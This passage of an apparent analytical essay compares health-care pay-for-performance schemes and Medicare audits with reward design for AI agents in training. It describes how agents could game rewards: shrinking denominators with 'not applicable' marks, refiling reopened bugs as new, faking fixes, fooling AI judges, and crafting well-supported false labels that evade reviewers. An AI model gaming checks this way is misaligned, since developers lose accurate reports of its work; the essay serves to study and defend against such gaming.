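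Patients' health is the better test. Hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell relative to unrelated admissions, by 2.7 percent in the first year and 7.7 percent by the third, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions QOF covered fell no faster than expected from a matched set of other countries. The scheme cost £5.86 billion in its first seven years, according to the University of York's *Incentives paid to general practitioners to improve health care have little impact* (2016).

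Doctors gamed some of the results. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and sat at the target. Practices could also change who counted. For most clinical measures, QOF calculated achievement as follows:

achievement = patients who met the standard / (patients with the condition − patients excluded)

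A practice could exclude patients for whom the standard was unsuitable, such as those who were dying, and patients who had ignored three invitations to attend. For blood pressure control in heart patients, points rose steadily from 0 when 25 percent of patients met the target to 19 when 70 percent did. If 63 of a practice's 100 heart patients met the target, the practice would earn 16 points. By excluding 10 of the other 37, it would reach 63/90, or 70 percent, and earn all 19 points without treating anyone differently.

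*Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) tested for this in 916 Scottish practices. Only practices below the upper threshold in the first year had a reason to exclude more patients in the second. Those practices did exclude more, and Gravelle and colleagues estimate that 10.9 percent of their exclusions may have been inappropriate. They may also have had patients who were harder to treat in ways not recorded in the data.

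Most practices did better than they needed to. About 91 percent reported achievement above the upper thresholds, and they could have treated 11.8 percent fewer patients without losing income. If an agent were trained only on such a score, the score would not reward it for exceeding the threshold. If the agent can mark a criterion as "not applicable," it can also shrink the denominator, as practices could.

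A similar experiment in US hospitals, the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, combined bonuses with public reporting. A 2009 study by Ryan found no evidence that the program affected deaths within 30 days from heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery, according to the review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. An English version, which began in 2008, scored hospitals on 25 recommended steps and three outcomes, according to *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*. In its first year, the top quarter of hospitals received a 4 percent bonus and the next quarter received 2 percent. Under such a ranking, a hospital can improve and still earn no bonus if others improve more.

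### All or nothing for a broken hip

QOF paid for each measure separately, but for older patients with a broken hip, England pays hospitals a bonus only if the patient receives all nine steps on a list. These include surgery within 36 hours, shared care by a surgeon and a geriatrician, memory tests before and after the operation, and a bone health assessment. In 2010 the health service lowered the basic price for these patients and added a bonus of £445, which it raised to £1,335 two years later.

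*Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling* (Grašič, Villaseñor and colleagues, 2025) compares England with Wales, whose hospitals report to the same national database but receive no bonus. The share of English patients who received the full set rose from 1 percent in the year before the bonus to 34 percent in its first year, and to 67 percent by 2014. In Wales the share never exceeded 6 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, Grašič and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the share by 52.5 percentage points. The largest yearly increase came in the first year, when the bonus was smallest.

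Better recording probably explains part of this. The database left a field blank when a hospital missed a step, so the researchers counted every blank as a failure. The share of patients with rehabilitation led by a geriatrician rose from 8 to 88 percent in one year in England, but it also rose from 20 to 76 percent in Wales, where there was no bonus. Comparing the two countries removes the changes they share, but not the effect of any extra effort English hospitals put into their records because money depended on them.

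Two findings suggest that treatment also changed. The bonus raised the share of patients who had surgery within 36 hours by 13.1 percentage points, and the time of an operation is presumably harder to misreport than shared care. Grašič and colleagues cite an earlier study by Metcalfe and others, which found that deaths within 30 days fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to Scotland.

Paying for a whole set of steps can produce more work than paying for each step, or less. Suppose a hospital can earn either £100 for each of two steps or £200 for doing both. If the first step costs £60 and the second £130, the hospital would do only the first under separate payments. Under the joint payment it would do both, because they cost £190 together. If the second step cost £160, the pair would cost £220, and the hospital would do neither under the joint payment but would still do the first under separate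 payments.

The rule also removes a hospital's financial reason to continue once it has missed a step. Hospitals in both countries were less likely to complete the steps after surgery if they had missed one before it. But the difference was about the same in England as in Wales, so Grašič and colleagues found no evidence that English hospitals gave up because they had lost the bonus. They suggest that staff may not have known it was gone. An agent has the whole log of its own work, so a developer should not count on it to continue after losing a bonus, particularly if the reward also penalizes each step.

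An all-or-nothing rule can also leave training with almost nothing to reinforce. If an agent meets each of nine criteria 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all nine in only 13 percent of attempts. At 50 percent each, it meets all nine about once in 500 attempts.

### The readmission penalty

Medicare's readmission penalty targets an outcome. A law passed in March 2010 required Medicare to penalize hospitals if too many patients were readmitted within 30 days of treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The penalties began in October 2012. Congress capped them at 1 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments at first and at 3 percent from 2015. Reported readmissions fell, but researchers still disagree about how much of the decline was real.

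One problem is risk adjustment, which works roughly like this:

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions / predicted readmissions)

Suppose 20 of 100 patients return, and their recorded illnesses predict 20 returns. If the average rate is 20 percent, the adjusted rate is also 20 percent. If recording more illnesses raises the prediction to 22, the adjusted rate drops to 18.2 percent, even though the same number of patients return.

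Hospitals did list more diagnoses on their claims. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues trace this to a new electronic claim form that let hospitals enter 25 diagnoses, up from nine or ten, starting in January 2011. In November 2010, 81 percent of claims had nine or ten diagnoses. By January 2011, 70 percent had eleven or more. When the researchers used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, the speedup in the decline of readmissions was 48 percent smaller.

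Ody and colleagues call this explanation mundane and doubt that it was gaming. The risk score came mainly from the previous year's claims, so a hospital could do little to change it when a heart patient arrived. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that secondary diagnoses rose 39 percent at hospitals subject to the penalty and 20 percent at control hospitals. Its researchers could not tell whether hospitals were gaming the penalty or treating sicker patients.

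The growing use of observation stays also affected the measure. A patient under observation may be in the same ward as inpatients, but the hospital bills for outpatient care, and Medicare does not count the stay as a readmission. In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) examined 8.9 million hospitalizations and found that readmissions for the three conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points when they counted only inpatient stays. When they included observation stays, the fall was 0.66 points, no larger than for other conditions. They had already limited each claim to nine diagnoses, so this correction is in addition to the one for longer diagnosis lists.

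Sabbatini and colleagues point out that Medicare was also auditing short inpatient stays at the time, which encouraged hospitals to use observation stays instead, so hospitals were not necessarily trying to escape the readmission penalty. The audits distorted the measure on which the penalty depended. In 2025, Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues noted in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* that the measure still left out observation stays and emergency visits.

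MedPAC defends the penalty by pointing out that readmissions without any risk adjustment fell from 16.7 percent in 2010 to 15.6 percent in 2016. Longer lists of diagnoses cannot explain that fall, although observation stays might explain some of it. MedPAC also argues that the patients hospitals still admitted were probably sicker, because milder cases had moved to outpatient care. Pneumonia admissions per person fell by 21.9 percent between 2010 and 2017. On this view, a modest fall in readmissions among sicker patients means that care improved. That is plausible, but it does not show that the penalty caused the improvement.

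Critics feared that hospitals would turn away returning patients who needed to be admitted. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) linked the penalty to a 1.4 percent decrease in readmissions among patients who came back to an emergency department. The decrease was 1.2 percent for problems that usually require admission, so it was not limited to doubtful cases.

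Studies of whether the penalty increased deaths conflict, partly because they count deaths from different starting points. A 2018 study by Wadhera and others linked the penalty to more deaths within 30 days of discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, according to MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*. The study found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that deaths after discharge among patients with these conditions were already rising before the penalty, and that the rise did not accelerate when Medicare announced or introduced it. Deaths in the hospital were falling over the same period, so some patients who would previously have died in the hospital may have died after discharge instead. The evidence that the penalty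 caused additional deaths is therefore weak, but it is enough to justify counting deaths from admission.

A developer who deducts points for every reopened bug could have the same problem as Medicare. If the agent can file a returning bug as a new one, the count of reopened bugs will fall while users report just as many failures. Counting all new reports about the same part of the program would catch the returning bugs that the agent files as new.

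### Adding a score or gating it

AI developers increasingly combine an outcome reward with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade the agent's work. Suppose an agent earns 9 points for fixing a bug and 1 rubric point each for reproducing the bug, explaining its cause, leaving unrelated code alone, and running a regression check. The developer can add the rubric points to the outcome reward in every attempt, or gate them, which means counting them only when the bug is fixed. It can also copy the English hip payment and award the four points only if the agent does all four things. The table leaves out the charge for steps and applies this all-or-nothing rule only to fixed bugs.

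| Attempt | Added | Gated | Gated, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed, four criteria met | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bug fixed, three criteria met | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Bug fixed, none met | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bug not fixed, four met | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bug not fixed, none met | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding and gating score attempts differently only when they fail, but this can change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent can make a serious attempt at a hard bug, which succeeds 30 percent of the time and meets one criterion. It can also make a tidy attempt that meets all four criteria but never fixes the bug. With added points, the serious attempt earns 0.3 × 9 + 1 = 3.7 on average and the tidy one earns 4, so training favors the tidy attempt. With gated points, the serious attempt earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average and the tidy one earns nothing.

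Gating has two drawbacks. If every attempt at a bug fails, they all earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from them, whereas added points would still reward an attempt that reproduced the bug. Gating also increases the reward for faking a fix. An agent that has met all four criteria but failed to fix the bug gains 9 points by faking a fix if the points are added, but 13 if they are gated. If a fake fix can easily pass the tests, the developer should therefore repair them before adding a gate.

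Added scores had mixed results in the training experiments described earlier. They slightly helped the models that Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained but hurt the one that Palandye and colleagues (2026) trained.

A rubric also depends on its grader, and an agent can learn to fool an AI judge, as one did in *Gaia2*. Criteria that software can check, such as whether the agent changed files outside the affected module, are harder to game than criteria such as "explains the cause clearly." But even a precise target is easy to game if whoever earns the reward also takes the measurement, as with British doctors' blood pressure readings.

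Health care also uses quality scores as gates. Medicare's joint-replacement scheme paid hospitals a bonus for savings only if they met a minimum standard of quality. Such a gate makes sense when the main reward is for economizing. A developer who rewards an agent for using fewer steps could likewise require a minimum rubric score.

### What Medicare's auditors saved

Quality measures apply to every case but capture only part of the work. Auditors can examine the work much more closely, but only in some cases. Medicare's largest audit program hired four private firms, each with its own region, to review claims and reclaim payments for unnecessary care. The firms kept 9 to 12.5 percent of what they recovered. From 2011 they could challenge hospital admissions they considered unnecessary, and at the program's peak they audited 4 percent of all admissions.

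Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimated the effect of audits by comparing hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border, where the firm on one side audited more aggressively than the firm on the other. Hospitals later admitted about 2 percent fewer Medicare patients where the share of admissions audited in 2011 was one percentage point higher. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90 percent of the saving came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and about 10 percent from payments the firms reclaimed.

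Shi reports that policymakers counted only recovered money and therefore missed most of the benefit of audits. A developer could make the same mistake by judging its reviews by the number of false reports they find, because a review that deters false reports will find few.

To test whether these audits harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred them when a patient's hospital stay crossed two midnights. Someone who reached the emergency department just after midnight was less likely to cross two midnights than someone who arrived just before, and so more likely to face an audit. After the rule took effect, hospitals admitted fewer patients who arrived after midnight. For patients of medium severity, the chance of admission fell by up to 25 percent, but they were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This suggests that many of the avoided admissions would have been unnecessary,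 although the data did not include deaths.

Medicare's savings were also larger than the reduction in the cost of providing care. Shi explains in an appendix that an observation stay probably costs a hospital about as much as a short inpatient stay, but Medicare pays two to three times as much for the inpatient stay. When a hospital moved a patient from inpatient to observation status, Medicare saved money even if the patient received nearly the same treatment.

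Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, roughly five times Medicare's own cost of about $34 to $42. Most of the hospitals' spending was a one-time expense in 2011, and some of it went to software that helps doctors judge whether an admission is necessary. Shi finds that such investments explain the cost better than ongoing paperwork does.

Hospitals filed so many appeals that by mid-2014 about 800,000 were waiting for an administrative judge. Medicare paused almost all the audits that year and offered hospitals 68 percent of the disputed payments if they dropped their appeals. The audits had also caused resentment because they were often wrong or fruitless. In 2011, 57 percent of manual reviews found no error, and another 6 percent found that Medicare had paid too little.

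### How large a penalty has to be

Becker's model of crime gives a formula for the penalty that a developer needs. Let g be the gain from a false report, q the chance that an audit catches it, and F the total amount deducted when it does. The average result of the false report is:

g − q × F

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which requires:

q × F ≥ g, or F ≥ g / q

Under scheme C in the bug example, an agent gains 20 points by labeling a minor bug as major. If audits catch 5 percent of these false labels, the total penalty must exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400 points for honest labeling to score higher on average. A 400-point penalty would take back the 20 points and fine the agent another 380. The agent would then break even on average, because it would gain 20 points in 95 cases out of 100 and lose 380 in the other five.

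| Share of false labels caught | Minimum total penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 400 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 100% | 20 |

Reviewers may not recognize every false label they audit. If they audit 5 percent of labels and recognize 80 percent of the false ones they see, they catch 4 percent of all false labels, and the minimum penalty rises to 500 points. Reviewers may also reject correct labels, which hurts honest agents. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct "major" labels they audit, an honest agent loses an average of 0.05 × 0.05 × 500 = 1.25 points on every major bug. The agent only broke even on those bugs before, so it now does better by skipping them. A very large penalty combined with careless reviewing would therefore discourage the hardest work.

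Medicare's audits do not fit this calculation well. Unless the auditor suspected fraud, a hospital that lost an audit normally had to return only the payment and paid no fine. Suppose a short inpatient stay pays $6,000, an observation stay pays $2,500, and both cost the hospital the same. If a hospital that loses an audit keeps nothing, the inpatient stay is more profitable on average unless the chance of being audited and losing exceeds 58 percent. At the peak, auditors examined only 4 percent of admissions, and in 2011 about 41 percent of audits led to a demand for repayment.

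Hospitals still cut admissions, for reasons the calculation leaves out. The audit firms concentrated on short stays, so the risk of an audit was well above average for a doubtful case. Each audit also took staff time, even if the hospital won. Shi's model also assumes that hospitals care about patients and do not want to admit people who won't benefit. An AI agent in training faces no penalty comparable to the lost staff time unless the developer adds one, so an audit that only takes back the undeserved reward will deter the agent less than it deterred hospitals.

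### When a penalty has to be experienced

A penalty that satisfies the formula may still fail to deter an agent, because a deduction affects training only when it occurs. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a minor bug and labels it honestly in two and falsely in two. Each false label has a 5 percent chance of being caught, and the total penalty is 400. The table shows the total push that training gives to the two false labels. The last column shows the push when the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, as some common algorithms do to keep their adjustments a similar size.

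| False labels caught | How often | Push on false labels | Push after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | +20 | +2.00 |
| One | 9.5% | −180 | −1.07 |
| Both | 0.25% | −380 | −2.00 |
| Average | | 0 | +1.70 |

Without rescaling, the average push is zero, as the deterrence condition implies. But nine in ten groups encourage false labels, and only rare, large corrections offset them. A short training run might include very few of these corrections.

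Rescaling makes the penalty almost ineffective. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks a deduction of 400 points to about the same size as a gain of 20, and it would do the same to a deduction of 4,000. In this example, reviewers would have to catch more than a third of the false labels before training discouraged them, however large the penalty. A developer who calculates a penalty from the economists' formula should therefore check how the training algorithm changes it.

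Increasing audits is usually safer than increasing fines. Unlike Medicare, a developer can also leave unchecked attempts out of training and reward only those whose labels a reviewer has verified. Medicare cannot do this because hospitals need money for every stay, audited or not, whereas an agent does not need a reward for every attempt. A false label is then rewarded only if the reviewer misses it. However, if the reviewer checks 5 percent of attempts, the developer can train on only that 5 percent.

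Missed cases matter more than their number suggests, because they are not a random selection. Say a reviewer recognizes 90 percent of false labels that come without support, but only 10 percent of those that come with a plausible list of affected modules. The developer audits half of all labels and deducts 100 points in total for each false one it finds. The average results are:

- unsupported false label: 20 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = −25
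- well-supported false label: 20 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = +15

Training will suppress unsupported false labels and reinforce well-supported ones. If the agent began with 20 unsupported false labels and ended with 40 well-supported ones, the number caught would fall from 9 to 2. The developer might conclude that the audits had worked, even though the number of false labels had doubled.

A fall in detected cheating is good news only if an independent measure confirms it. The planted bugs suggested earlier can provide that measure, as long as their results are never part of the reward.

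### Hidden tests as a complete audit

Hidden tests let a developer audit every piece of finished work, though only for the faults that the tests cover. Because no work escapes the audit by chance, the penalty can be modest. The agent in the earlier example saves 1 point per bug by skipping a regression check. In the worse of the two cases considered, 8 of every 100 unchecked fixes contain a fault that the check would have found. If hidden tests catch every such fault, a deduction of more than 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 points for each faulty fix makes the check worthwhile for the agent.

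The developer can do better by setting the deduction equal to the harm, and doesn't have to work out in advance whether the check is useful. Each fault takes 25 steps to repair later, so suppose the agent loses 25 points for it. When 8 fixes in 100 are faulty, an agent that skips the check loses an average of 2 points per fix and saves 1, so it learns to run the check. When only 2 in 100 are faulty, it loses an average of 0.5 points and saves 1, so it learns to skip the check, which is also right for the developer.

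If the tests are expensive and the developer runs them on only one fix in five, the deduction has to be 125 points by the same reasoning, and the problems with rare penalties return. If the tests catch only half of the faults, the agent will also learn to avoid those faults and neglect the rest.

Training reinforces whatever passes the tests that affect the reward, so hiding those tests from the agent does not prevent it from becoming fitted to them. A developer therefore needs two sets of hidden tests, one for the reward and another used only to judge the finished agent. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the agent does well on the second set, the agent has been selected for passing those tests too, and the developer needs new ones.
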